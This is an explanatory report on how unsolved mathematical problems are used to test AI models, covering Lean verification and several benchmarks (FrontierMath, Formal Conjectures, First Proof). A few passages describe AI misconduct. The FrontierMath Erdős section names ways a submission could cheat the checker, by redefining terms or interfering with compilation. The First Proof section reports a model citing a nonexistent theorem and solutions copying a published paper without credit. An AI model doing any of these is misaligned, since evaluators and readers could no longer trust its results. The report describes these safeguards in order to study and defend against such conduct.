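# Unsolved Mathematical Conjectures as Tests of AI Models, and the Case Against the Practice

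## Why unsolved problems are used to test AI

Since 2025, AI companies and independent evaluators have tested AI models on unsolved mathematical problems. A model receives a problem from the research literature, works on it for hours or days, and returns an answer for people or programs to check. A correct answer is new mathematics as well as a test result, and companies cite such answers as evidence of how capable their models are. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the best-known problems in mathematics, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on the prime numbers. Some mathematicians have objected to the practice because they doubt what it measures, and others because of its effects on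 their field.

### Conjecture, proof and counterexample

A conjecture is a precise statement that many people think is true but nobody has proved or disproved. An elementary example is Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A prime is a number above 1 that only 1 and itself divide. So 4 = 2 + 2, 10 = 3 + 7 and 100 = 3 + 97. Mathematicians generally believe the conjecture, but as of early 2026 nobody had proved it.

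Checking cases can never prove Goldbach's conjecture, because there are infinitely many even numbers. A proof has to cover all of them through a chain of logical steps from accepted assumptions. Disproving the conjecture would take only one counterexample, an even number N greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes. Anyone could confirm such an N by checking that N − p is not prime for any prime p up to N/2, unless N were too large for a computer to finish.

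If a conjecture is true, no counterexample exists, so a model's failure to find one reveals nothing about its ability. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a test set of unsolved problems from January 2026, excludes such searches for this reason. The term "open problem" covers any mathematical question without a known answer, whether or not anyone has conjectured what the answer is.

### What Lean checks

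Referees traditionally check a proof by reading it, which is slow and lets mistakes through. A formal proof spells out every step down to the basic rules of logic, so a computer can check it. The most popular software for this among mathematicians is Lean, a programming language that Leo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). Its users share a library called Mathlib, with nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions that any new proof can cite. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives this library as the main reason for choosing Lean over its rivals. Lean's core program, the kernel, accepts or rejects each proof. An author can type "sorry" in place of a missing argument, but evaluators who grade with Lean reject any proof that still depends on a "sorry".

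Translating a statement or a proof from ordinary mathematical prose into Lean is called formalization, and it used to be very laborious. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on how densely spheres can fill space, took about 20 work-years, according to Hales. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that AI had formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, in 13 million lines. Models can now write their answers in Lean, so tests can use a computer to grade them.

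Lean cannot check whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. Proof assistants "check the proposition they have been given", as Yates (2026) puts it in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives an example using Fermat's Last Theorem. Under the theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. The Lean version in the post lets a, b and c be any of Lean's natural numbers, which include 0, so the statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. It still compiles without an error. Lean's kernel would reject any proof of this statement but accept a short disproof, and a careless reader might conclude that a computer had refuted a theorem Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s.

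Slips like this are common. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind collection that currently has 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean. The collection's maintainers have so far fixed 291 that did not capture the intended mathematics. Some statements also take a long time to read. Xena reports that just stating the Hodge conjecture, which concerns the geometry of polynomial equations, takes more than 10,000 lines of Lean on top of Mathlib. A formal statement can also be correct but cover less than the paper's headline result. Of about 290 papers that OpenAI published with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 came with code that does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did.

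To check AI-written Lean code carefully, people take four steps: they confirm that the formal statement is the right one, compile the code, confirm that it proves exactly that statement, and run the finished proof through independent checking programs. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports all four steps for Alpöge's proof, a day after the proof was released. Confirming the statement was the easy part, because *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described a formal version of the hypothesis well before anyone had a proof.

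### How earlier benchmarks failed

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. Mathematics suits this purpose because its answers are right or wrong and can be checked without a laboratory. But a benchmark stops being useful for comparison once the leading models answer nearly everything correctly. Skuse's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* describes several cases. One of the first benchmarks, Google DeepMind's Mathematics Dataset of 2019, held well over 100 million school-level questions. Some of the best models scored roughly 35% at release, and by 2023 the leading ones scored above 90%. MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, came out in 2021. Models scored about 5% at first and an average computer science PhD student scored about 40%, but in 2024 OpenAI's o1 reached 94.8%.

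At that point a benchmark is saturated, meaning that every strong model scores near the top and the score no longer separates them. Tests that require formal proofs have become saturated too. *Formal Conjectures* reports that systems now routinely solve over 99% of miniF2F, a benchmark of high-school-level mathematics in formal languages. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, the top contest for school pupils, Google DeepMind's systems solved four of the six problems in 2024, but people had first translated the questions into formal language, and some problems took days of computing. In 2025 experimental systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six from the plain text, within the contest's time limits.

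Contamination is harder to spot because you can't tell from a model's score whether it solved the problems or remembered the solutions. Companies train models on text from the web, where people post solutions to benchmark problems, so a later model can score well from memory. *Formal Conjectures* names miniF2F and PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems, among the benchmarks with this weakness.

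One remedy is to keep the questions secret, as Epoch AI did with much of its original FrontierMath, a set of more than 350 very hard problems with known answers. Secrecy protects the answers, but outsiders cannot inspect the questions or rerun the test, so they have to take the score largely on trust.

Another problem is that many of these benchmarks grade only the final answer. GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school problems that OpenAI released in 2021, includes one in which one dean teaches a class of 120 and another teaches two classes, each an eighth of that size. The correct answer is the combined total, 150, and a model that reaches it through bad reasoning still gets full marks. This hardly matters for school arithmetic, but in research mathematics the argument is most of what people want, and a final number doesn't show whether the model had one. Grading only final answers also restricts what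 a test can ask, since hard questions with short, clean answers become difficult to write as models improve.

### The turn to open problems

An unsolved problem avoids several of these failures. Nobody has written the answer down, so no model can have memorized it, and the test's makers can publish the question without spoiling the test. The main argument of *Formal Conjectures* is that the first proof the kernel accepts is therefore a signal free of contamination.

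That is mostly right, with two qualifications from the same paper. A model may have had access to partial results and discussions of the problem, as any human researcher would. And a problem is sometimes listed as open only because the people who listed it missed an existing solution. The project fixed one set of 100 supposedly open statements so that later models could be tested on the same list. Of these, 17 have since been reclassified as solved, and the answers to three of those were already in the literature.

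Open problems also have no upper limit on difficulty. An olympiad has a perfect score, and once models approach it, the contest can measure little further progress. A model that solves the easier open problems can still be tested on harder ones. The mathematicians who supplied Epoch AI's problems guessed how long the best-placed human expert would need for an even chance of success, and their guesses ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years.

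A solution to an unsolved problem might also matter to people with no interest in comparing models. A model that scores 95% on MATH has produced solutions that people already had. Epoch AI chose problems from mathematicians' own research that the mathematicians wanted to see solved, and called any solution by an AI "a meaningful advance in the frontier of human knowledge".

Each of these advantages has a matching difficulty. There is no answer key, so evaluators need another way to check answers. Nobody knows how hard an unsolved problem is, and the mathematicians who made those time estimates for Epoch AI generally stressed that the estimates might be "no better than noise". Only one solver can be first, and once the solution is public, later models can look it up, so they no longer face the same test.

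### Famous problems and the Millennium Prizes

Most open problems are meaningful only to specialists. Few non-mathematicians could name one of the Erdős problems, a list of more than 1,200 questions that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed during his career. Yet AI's greatest mathematical successes as of August 2026 had come on these problems, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026).

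A famous problem is easier for the public to appreciate than a benchmark percentage because it has a history. Someone who cannot follow a line of the proof can still understand that people had worked on the Riemann hypothesis for 160 years, or on the problem of fluid motion for roughly 90, the figure given in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). Prize money also helps, and it appears in the headlines of Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), Freiberger's *Has AI cracked a $1m maths problem?* (2026) and Howlett's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* (2026). Howlett's article also reports a mathematician's comparison with the 1997 chess match in which IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov.

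The Clay Mathematics Institute, a foundation that supports mathematical research, offers the money. In Paris on 24 May 2000, the institute announced a $7 million fund, with $1 million for each of seven problems. David Hilbert had presented his famous list of 23 problems in the same city a century earlier. According to the institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), one purpose of the prizes is to make the general public aware that mathematics is full of important unsolved problems. The table shows the status of the seven problems in late November 2026, according to MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems*.

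| Problem | What it asks, roughly | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture | Whether a certain function reveals how plentiful the rational points on an elliptic curve are | Unsolved |
| Hodge conjecture | Whether certain features of spaces defined by polynomials come from smaller spaces of the same kind | Unsolved |
| Navier–Stokes equations | Whether smooth three-dimensional fluid motion can break down | Proposed solution: OpenAI's computer-checked proof of September 2026 that it can, under a smooth outside force; no prize yet |
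| P versus NP | Whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check | Unsolved |
| Poincaré conjecture | Whether every closed three-dimensional space without holes is a sphere, up to stretching | Grigori Perelman proved it in 2002–2003 |
| Riemann hypothesis | Whether the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function all have real part 1/2 | Alpöge and Claude proved it in November 2026; no prize yet |
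| Yang–Mills existence and mass gap | Whether a quantum theory of a certain kind exists mathematically and has a smallest positive energy | OpenAI produced a construction in 2026; the mass gap is open |

Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), a proof must be published in a qualifying outlet, normally a refereed one, then undergo at least two years of scrutiny and gain general acceptance among mathematicians before a special committee reviews it for the prize. For Navier–Stokes and P versus NP, an answer in either direction can qualify. For the other five problems, a counterexample can win the prize if it effectively resolves the problem, but one that only forces a rewording earns a smaller award. The institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), issued three days after OpenAI's announcement, described the process as "deliberately unhurried".

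### Main events, 2025 to December 2026

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, sets the olympiad gold medals of mid-2025 beside the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The two are 16 months apart.

- **May 2025:** Google DeepMind releases Formal Conjectures.
- **July 2025:** Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.
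- **October 2025:** Erdős problem 707 falls, with an AI-written formal proof, according to the timeline on Lean's website.
- **January 2026:** Epoch AI launches FrontierMath: Open Problems.
- **February 2026:** Eleven mathematicians set AI systems the First Proof challenge, ten questions from their own research.
- **4 September 2026:** Anthropic announces the formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem.
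- **8 September 2026:** OpenAI publishes its Navier–Stokes proof.
- **6 October 2026:** OpenAI releases 722 articles of new results, as Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) recounts.
- **26 October 2026:** OpenAI announces its Yang–Mills construction.
- **20 November 2026:** Alpöge releases the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.
- **21 November 2026:** The Lean and Mathlib communities certify that proof.
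- **4 December 2026:** The Clay Mathematics Institute reaffirms the principles behind its prize rules.

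## Test sets built from unsolved problems

Open problems are easy to collect, and Bespoke Labs' *ConjectureBench* contains 14,865 of them. Turning them into a test is much harder because someone has to check new answers, and a specialist can spend days on a single proof. Epoch AI and Google DeepMind leave most of the checking to computers by asking for either an object that a program can test or a proof in Lean. *First Proof* instead uses human referees and questions whose answers mathematicians had already found but not yet published.

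### FrontierMath: Open Problems

Epoch AI's first set of unsolved problems contains only problems whose answers are hard to find and easy to check. One was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions, and the order is the number of rows. Mathematicians have long conjectured that one exists for every order divisible by 4, and until August 2026 the smallest such order without a known example was 668. A grid of that size can be filled in 2^446,224 ways, too many to try. A computer can check a finished grid in a few seconds by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows.

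Each problem in the set has its own verifier, a program that makes this kind of check. The mathematicians who propose a problem usually write its verifier. They also supply test cases, the exact prompt and an account of the problem's history, according to the call for problems on the website of 3Blue1Brown, a mathematics video channel. Epoch AI pays them for this, and the fee depends mainly on how complicated the verifier is.

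Some problems require a construction that works for every positive integer, which no program can check case by case. For these, Epoch AI asks for an algorithm and runs it on large integers for which nobody knows a construction. An algorithm that handles all of them probably works in general, but passing the test doesn't prove that it does. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* defends this looser standard with the example of factoring. If a model wrote a program that could factor certain very large integers within a short time limit, the program would almost certainly contain a mathematical breakthrough, even without a proof that it always works.

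### From statement to verifier: the group M23

The problem in Epoch AI's *Inverse Galois* is to find a polynomial whose Galois group is the Mathieu group M23. The Galois group of a polynomial with rational coefficients consists of the ways to shuffle its roots that preserve every algebraic relation among them. For example, (x² − 2)(x² − 3) has the four roots √2, −√2, √3 and −√3. A shuffle in the group may swap √2 with −√2, because both square to 2, but not √2 with √3. Only four of the 24 possible shuffles preserve every relation.

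The problem is to find a polynomial of degree 23 with rational coefficients whose Galois group is M23. A polynomial's Galois group consists of the permutations of its roots that preserve every algebraic relation with rational coefficients among them. For most polynomials of degree 23, the group contains all of the roughly 2.6 × 10²² permutations, whereas M23 contains only 10,200,960. M23 is one of the 26 sporadic groups, which are basic building blocks of finite groups that belong to no infinite family. Mathematicians want to know whether every finite group is the Galois group of some polynomial with rational coefficients, and by 1989 they had shown that such polynomials exist for the other 25 sporadic groups.

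A program can test a candidate by factoring it modulo a prime p, with each coefficient replaced by its remainder on division by p. For all but finitely many primes, the degrees of the factors match the cycle lengths of some shuffle in the Galois group. If the factors have degrees 15, 5 and 3, for example, the group contains a shuffle with cycles of 15, 5 and 3 roots. There are 1,255 ways to split 23 roots into cycles, and only 12 of them occur in M23. None of the 12 includes a cycle of length 13, so a factor of degree 13 at any of these primes rules the candidate out. If thousands of primes give only permitted patterns, in the right proportions, the group is almost certainly M23, and algebra software can then determine it exactly.

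Epoch AI pairs the problem with a warm-up, which is to find a polynomial whose group is M22. This group is closely related to M23, and mathematicians already have examples of polynomials for M22. Warm-ups test whether a model interprets the instructions correctly and whether the verifier works. In the January 2026 pilot, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think could generally solve the warm-ups but showed little promise on the open problems. They sometimes identified a problem as open and stopped trying.

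*The Mathieu Group M23 Is a Galois Group over Q*, by Huang, Jackson and colleagues, gives an explicit polynomial of degree 23. The team had worked with AI, which made it hard for Epoch AI to decide whom to credit. One team member said that "it would be practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and the AI reasoning. On 11 August 2026 Epoch AI marked the problem as solved by humans, because its rules at the time credited AI only if the core ideas came unambiguously from AI.

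The next day it marked the Hadamard problem as solved by AI. The decision was provisional and relied on the word of an Anthropic researcher, who credited three people and Claude. Nechita (2026) recounts in *New Hadamard matrices* that Alpöge had announced the matrix on X, along with others that filled every remaining gap up to order 2000.

In September, Epoch AI added a third label, "human + AI", for problems that AI did not solve alone but that would probably have stayed open without it. It advises anyone who needs only two categories to count these as AI solutions. Relabeling alone could therefore move a solution like the one for M23 from the human count to the AI count.

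### Judging which problems matter

A verifier can tell whether an answer is right, but people have to judge whether the question was worth asking. Epoch AI has three mathematicians on its editorial board: Thomas Bloom of Manchester, who runs the website that catalogues the Erdős problems, Daniel Litt of Toronto and Dan Romik of the University of California, Davis. They review each proposal, and the set sorts problems into four tiers:

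- **Moderately Interesting:** the problem is at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams have worked on it.
- **Solid Result:** a strong researcher in the area would be happy if their typical output addressed problems of this quality.
- **Major Advance:** the typical researcher in a field as broad as number theory would take note and probably learn the outline of the solution.
- **Breakthrough:** the typical mathematician in any field would want to hear of it, and it might be among the best results of the year.

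When in doubt, Epoch AI chose the lower tier, to avoid having to downgrade a problem after a model had solved it. It has had to do worse than downgrade. The first problem in the set that AI solved was a 2019 conjecture on hypergraphs by Will Brian and Paul Larson, which GPT-5.4 Pro settled in March 2026. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* celebrated the result and quoted Brian's plans to publish it. In July Epoch AI removed the problem, having decided that it had never met the minimum bar for notability. (A conjecture from 2019 would also fail the ten-year rule.)

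By mid-September Epoch AI had withdrawn five problems because the problems themselves were flawed. Two, including the hypergraph problem, turned out not to be important enough. Another asked for a counterexample, and Epoch AI lost confidence that any was small enough for the verifier to check. The other two had verifiers that could not reliably recognize a correct solution. One of them asked for an algorithm to decide whether a knot has unknotting number one, meaning a single crossing change can untie it. Epoch AI had used that problem in January as its example of a Breakthrough.

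The editors acknowledge the set's weaknesses in their commentary for Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*. Some of the problems are ones "I frankly do not care for," Litt writes, though he defers to specialists. He also expects some verifiers to measure something weaker than the problem asks for, or to contain a loophole that a model can find. For problems that ask a solver to beat an existing record, he thinks people can judge only afterwards whether the model had a new idea or just used more computing power.

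Romik points out that the whole format treats proofs and disproofs unequally. With the Riemann hypothesis, for example, a verifier could have checked a disproof, which might consist of one zero off the critical line, but not a proof.

Percentage scores also mean little in this format. A verifier can confirm only that an object has the required properties, so it cannot settle a problem when no such object exists. Epoch AI estimates that 10% to 40% of its problems have no solution that a verifier could accept. It retires each problem once anyone solves it, so later models are tested on a different set.

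Epoch AI runs each model four times per problem in its own tests, with up to a million tokens of output per run. It stopped displaying failed attempts on its website in June 2026. It also sells access to the verifiers, and OpenAI is the only buyer so far. Buyers must report any success to Epoch AI and to the mathematician who contributed the problem, but the published terms include no such requirement for failures. Outsiders can therefore see which problems have been solved but not how many attempts it took.

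### Formal Conjectures and wrongly formalized statements

Most open problems require a proof of a general statement, which a verifier like Epoch AI's cannot check. Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures can include them because it states each problem in Lean. The late-2026 version has 7,559 statements, of which 1,642 are open conjectures and 2,923 are results that mathematicians have proved on paper. The rest are supporting statements, such as textbook facts and tests of definitions. Each open conjecture has the placeholder "sorry" where the proof should go, and a model has to replace it with a proof that Lean's kernel accepts, or prove the conjecture's negation.

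These figures count statements, and one problem can produce several. AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system that combines a language model with a specialized Lean prover, attempted all 353 Erdős statements then in the collection and resolved nine. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) found that the nine statements came from seven problems, and judged that the system had unambiguously resolved four of the seven. For one of the other three problems, it had proved only a variant.

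A few problems require a value, such as the smallest number n with some property. The solver must supply both the number and a proof that it is correct. A model could enter "the smallest n with this property" as its answer and prove it correct without having found a number. Lean cannot check whether an answer is useful, so a person still has to review it.

The maintainers had fixed 291 wrongly formalized statements, and *Formal Conjectures* attributes 252 of them to errors in the translation into Lean. In 140 of these, the translator had left out a condition or otherwise misstated the problem, and in 103 the translator had misunderstood how Lean represents something. One definition was meant to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every power of x, and the coefficients above its degree are zero, which is even. No polynomial satisfied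 the definition until the maintainers restricted it to powers up to the degree.

The remaining 39 errors came from the sources. Some sources left out a condition because any specialist would assume it. Such an omission can stay in print for decades because human readers supply the condition without noticing. For example, Erdős problem 728 concerns when one product of factorials divides another, and its published wording lacked an upper limit on two of the numbers, which made the problem trivial.

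AI systems are now one of the main ways to find these errors. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's Lean prover, regularly tries to prove and disprove statements across the collection, and people inspect the results. If it quickly settles a conjecture that experts thought was hard, the most likely explanation is that the formal statement is wrong. According to the paper, these inspections mostly turn up incorrectly formalized statements.

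A draft of Erdős problem 918, about colouring infinite graphs, required certain parts of the graph to need exactly ℵ₀ colours, where ℵ₀ is the size of the set of whole numbers. Erdős wrote "at most ℵ₀" in one paper but not in another. AlphaProof found a trivial solution to the draft, and the maintainers corrected the wording.

The collection also includes 2,144 easy statements that test new definitions, and 98% of them have proofs. If a prover can refute a simple case known to be true, the definition must be wrong.

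An audit of 100 statements from the collection, none of them open conjectures, still found at least 14 that did not match their source. Seven were slightly different but still valid problems, four were impossible to prove as written, and three were too weak, so a model might get credit for proving less than the real result. Errors may well be more common among the open conjectures, since many of the 100 were simple test statements and a full proof, which an open conjecture lacks, often exposes mistakes. A person therefore inspects every result on an open conjecture before the project counts it.

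A correct statement of a problem is more useful if it was written before the proof. OpenAI's Lean proof on the Navier–Stokes equations used the collection's statement, with changes only to such things as notation and imports, so readers did not have to wonder whether OpenAI had picked a convenient version of the problem.

By definition, every system started at 0% on the fixed set of 100 open conjectures. Google DeepMind's first runs on it, with modest budgets, also solved none. Since then, 17 problems have moved to the solved list, but the solutions came from many different efforts, so they don't amount to a score for any one model.

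Models can be compared directly on a second fixed set of 100 statements, mostly known results for which they must write the Lean proof. Claude Opus 5 proved 38.6% of these when it had to write each proof in one go, and 68%, the highest result in the late-2026 paper, when it could use tools and test its work in Lean. These scores measure skill at formalization more than discovery, and the gap between them shows how much a score can depend on the set-up.

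### FrontierMath Erdős

Half of the open conjectures in Google DeepMind's collection come from Erdős problems, which vary greatly in importance and difficulty. Some are central to a field, while others were forgotten until Bloom's website revived interest in them, and were then solved with standard techniques. Bloom himself had criticized the use of his list as a benchmark because of this variation. In August 2026 Epoch AI asked him to choose the problems he considered both hard and important, and he chose 65 of the 652 still open. Each had to be a problem whose solution, if a person had found it, would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Adamczewski and Bloom call the choice "very personal and subjective", and seven of the problems concern a single topic, Sidon sets.

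The 65 problems became 68 Lean conjectures, 50 of them from Formal Conjectures. Epoch AI used AI to formalize the other 18, and Bloom checked the results. Three of the 68 come from the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, which is to find the fewest colours needed to paint the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same colour. Mathematicians know the answer is 5, 6 or 7 (unless the usual axioms leave it undecided), and the benchmark has a separate conjecture for each. A proof of any one would settle all three, so a single theorem could be worth more than 4% of the total score.

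The test's rules respond to a complaint the mathematician Terence Tao made in a 2026 lecture about AI results on open problems: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Every model attempts every conjecture once, with no human help and a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. The models have no internet access, but they can search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers from before the end of 2022.

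The checker has to guard against cheating. A submission could redefine a term in the conjecture so that the conjecture becomes trivially true, or run code during compilation that interferes with the verdict. Comparator, a program from the organization that develops Lean, compiles the submission in isolation. It then confirms that the statement and everything it depends on are identical to a trusted copy, and replays the whole proof through Lean's kernel.

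Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gave the first results on 1 September. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 conjectures. Two older OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and two from Anthropic (Claude Fable 5 and 5.1) solved none. Astra's two solutions cost $218 and $247.

It also disproved the conjecture in Erdős problem 1, which he called "perhaps my first serious problem", but that solution cost $405 and did not count. The problem concerns sets of positive whole numbers in which no two different subsets have the same sum. The powers of 2 have this property, as does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is smaller than the 8 in {1, 2, 4, 8}. Erdős conjectured in 1931 that the largest member of such a set of n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra showed that no fixed fraction works, because the largest member can be an arbitrarily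 small fraction of 2ⁿ.

Epoch AI made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, the model solved five conjectures at a total cost of more than $220,000, or about $44,000 each, compared with roughly $10,000 per solution in the benchmark run. Astra solved one conjecture in all six attempts, but took three attempts to get one solution to each of two others, so a score based on one attempt per problem depends partly on chance. A company that announced only the five solutions would give a very different impression of the same model than the 3% does.

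A model can also score low without lacking mathematical ideas. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how often the same distance can occur among points in the plane, in 18 pages of ordinary prose. A later Lean formalization ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a deep theorem that the prose version could cite but that was missing from Lean's library. A model with the same idea and a $300 budget would very probably have scored zero. This is the best argument for keeping Epoch AI's older set, where a model can submit its answer without writing Lean.

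The set is also quickly losing unsolved problems. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by somebody, many of them in OpenAI's mass release earlier that month. No model that Epoch AI had tested by then had training data recent enough to include these solutions. For later models, Epoch AI can drop the conjectures solved before those models' training data ends and compare all models on the rest, which will be fewer and probably harder.

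### First Proof

*First Proof* avoids some of these difficulties by using problems that are not strictly open. A mathematician has solved each one in their own research but has not published the answer, so every problem has a solution of known length that no model can have read. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) chose questions with proofs of about five pages or less, and most were intermediate steps from larger papers. They published ten on 6 February 2026, posted encrypted answers and promised the key for 13 February.

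The first round produced no reliable score. Anyone could enter, and there was no formal grading. OpenAI tried the questions with an unreleased model and believed that at least five of its ten answers were probably correct, but The Stack reports that its researchers had prompted the model along the way and kept no clear transcripts. Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* quotes OpenAI's admission that its staff had sometimes suggested "retrying strategies that appeared fruitful in earlier attempts", which the rules did not allow. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that some entries were also nearly impossible to check.

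The organizers ran every test in the second round themselves because they could not otherwise be sure how much people had helped (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). They accepted only publicly available models and harnesses (programs that coordinate calls to such models), which excluded internal models like OpenAI's first-round entry.

The problems have proofs of up to eight pages. In a preliminary test, their authors gave them to several public models with a 30-minute limit, and the models solved none of the final ten. The set therefore leaves out questions that those models could answer quickly, so the results do not measure the success rate on everyday research questions.

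Four systems then had one try at each problem, within 24 hours. They produced 39 solutions instead of 40 because a technical fault left one system without a solution to one problem. Thirty specialists graded the solutions, two or three to each, without knowing which system had written them. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions that an expert could make without a second review.

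At least one system passed 7 of the 10 problems. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own passed five, at a total cost of $117. ProofCouncil, a harness that a team from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University built mainly on the same model, passed six for $3,186. A harness from the University of California, Los Angeles, passed five for $4,799, and one from Princeton, whose run had technical faults, passed one.

The time people had needed to solve a problem was a poor guide to whether the systems could solve it. Problem 6, about lattices built from trees, had taken its two authors four to five months, but two systems solved it essentially without flaw. Problem 4, in metric geometry, had taken its author about two weeks of part-time work, but no system made substantial progress on it.

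Referees also noticed things that a verifier or Lean would miss. Several solutions to problem 2 followed a published paper by the problem's author, in places line by line, without crediting it. A correct proof for a stochastic equation in problem 5 used a new approach that impressed the referees.

Lean would have been better at catching a different fault, a false citation. On problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited an earlier paper for a theorem almost equivalent to the one it had to prove, but the paper contains no such theorem. In Lean, the model would have had to prove the cited theorem too.

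Human grading is laborious to repeat because experts must do another round of reading for each new system. First Proof can also use each problem only once. The organizers planned a third batch for August to October 2026. The table compares the designs and gives the latest results for each.

| Test set | Answer key | Checker | Attempts | Who runs the models | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
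| FrontierMath: Open Problems | None | A separate program for each problem, then a mathematician | Four per problem in Epoch AI's tests; unknown elsewhere | Epoch AI; buyers of verifier access can run their own | No percentage score; AI credited with the order-668 Hadamard matrix, provisionally (12 August 2026) |
| Formal Conjectures, open statements | None | Lean's kernel, then a person who inspects the result | No limit | Anyone | 17 of a fixed set of 100 now count as solved (late 2026) |
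| FrontierMath Erdős | None | Comparator | One per conjecture, up to $300 and 72 hours | Epoch AI | GPT-6 Astra 3%, four other models 0% (1 September 2026) |
| First Proof, first round | Unpublished proofs, encrypted for a week | Informal discussion | No limit | Participants | OpenAI believed at least 5 of its 10 answers were correct (February 2026) |
| First Proof, second round | Unpublished proofs | Two or three expert referees per solution | One per problem | The organizers | Best system 6 of 10; all systems together 7 of 10 (10 June 2026) |

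## How AI companies run internal models on famous problems

OpenAI's best-known mathematical results came from its own tests of internal models, which are models it has trained but not released. In its 1 August 2026 announcement, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI described such testing as routine: "We also continue to evaluate our models on open research problems during development." Between May and September 2026, the tests grew from a single answer by one model to a joint effort by about 10,000 agents, which are running copies of a model that work over many steps and can use tools.

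### The unit-distance conjecture

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n.

A finer grid gives more pairs of points at distance 1. Among the points with whole-number coordinates, each point has 12 others at a distance of exactly 5. Four lie directly left, right, above and below, and the other eight are reached by steps such as 3 across and 4 up, since 3² + 4² = 5². Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns those distances into 1, so n points form about 6n pairs. Using the distance √325 instead gives each point 24 neighbours, or about 12n pairs. By choosing the best distance for each n, Erdős got a count that grows slightly faster than any fixed multiple of n.

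Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. More precisely, he conjectured that for any exponent above 1, say 1.001, no set of n points has more than n^1.001 unit distances once n is large enough. Most experts believed him, although the best proven upper bound, from 1984, was a constant multiple of n^(4/3).

OpenAI's model disproved Erdős's conjecture by showing that, for some fixed number δ above 0, there are infinitely many n for which some arrangement of n points has at least n^(1+δ) unit distances. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014. For a million points, n^0.014 is only about 1.2, so the new arrangements beat the grid only for enormous sets.

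The construction generalizes Erdős's grid, whose points can be written as a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced this number system with more complicated ones, called algebraic number fields, and let their degree, a measure of their size, grow without limit. Each field yields a set of points and a set of steps of length 1 between them. Both sets grow exponentially with the degree, so the number of steps from a typical point is a fixed power of the number of points, as the disproof requires. In Erdős's grid, the number system never changes, and the number of steps grows more slowly than any fixed power. The class number and the discriminant of the fields could grow fast enough to cancel the gain, but a theorem of Golod and Shafarevich, well known to number theorists, supplies an infinite sequence of fields in which they don't.

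OpenAI (2026) announced the disproof of the unit distance conjecture on 20 May. The company had been running a new general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős problems to see whether advanced models could contribute to research. It had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or aimed it at this problem. According to a footnote in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), the model produced the proof in one go, and people then improved the exposition with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI asked outside mathematicians to check the argument. Nine of them wrote the *Remarks*, which include a shorter proof and call part of the model's version "unnecessarily subtle". OpenAI did not report how many problems were in the collection or how many the model failed to solve.

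This problem was much harder than most that AI had solved before. On 16 April Thomas Bloom had put it on a list of his top ten Erdős problems, partly to answer people who thought all Erdős problems were trivial. OpenAI called it the first prominent open problem "solved autonomously by AI" and wrote that the proof "demonstrates the depth of reasoning these systems now support".

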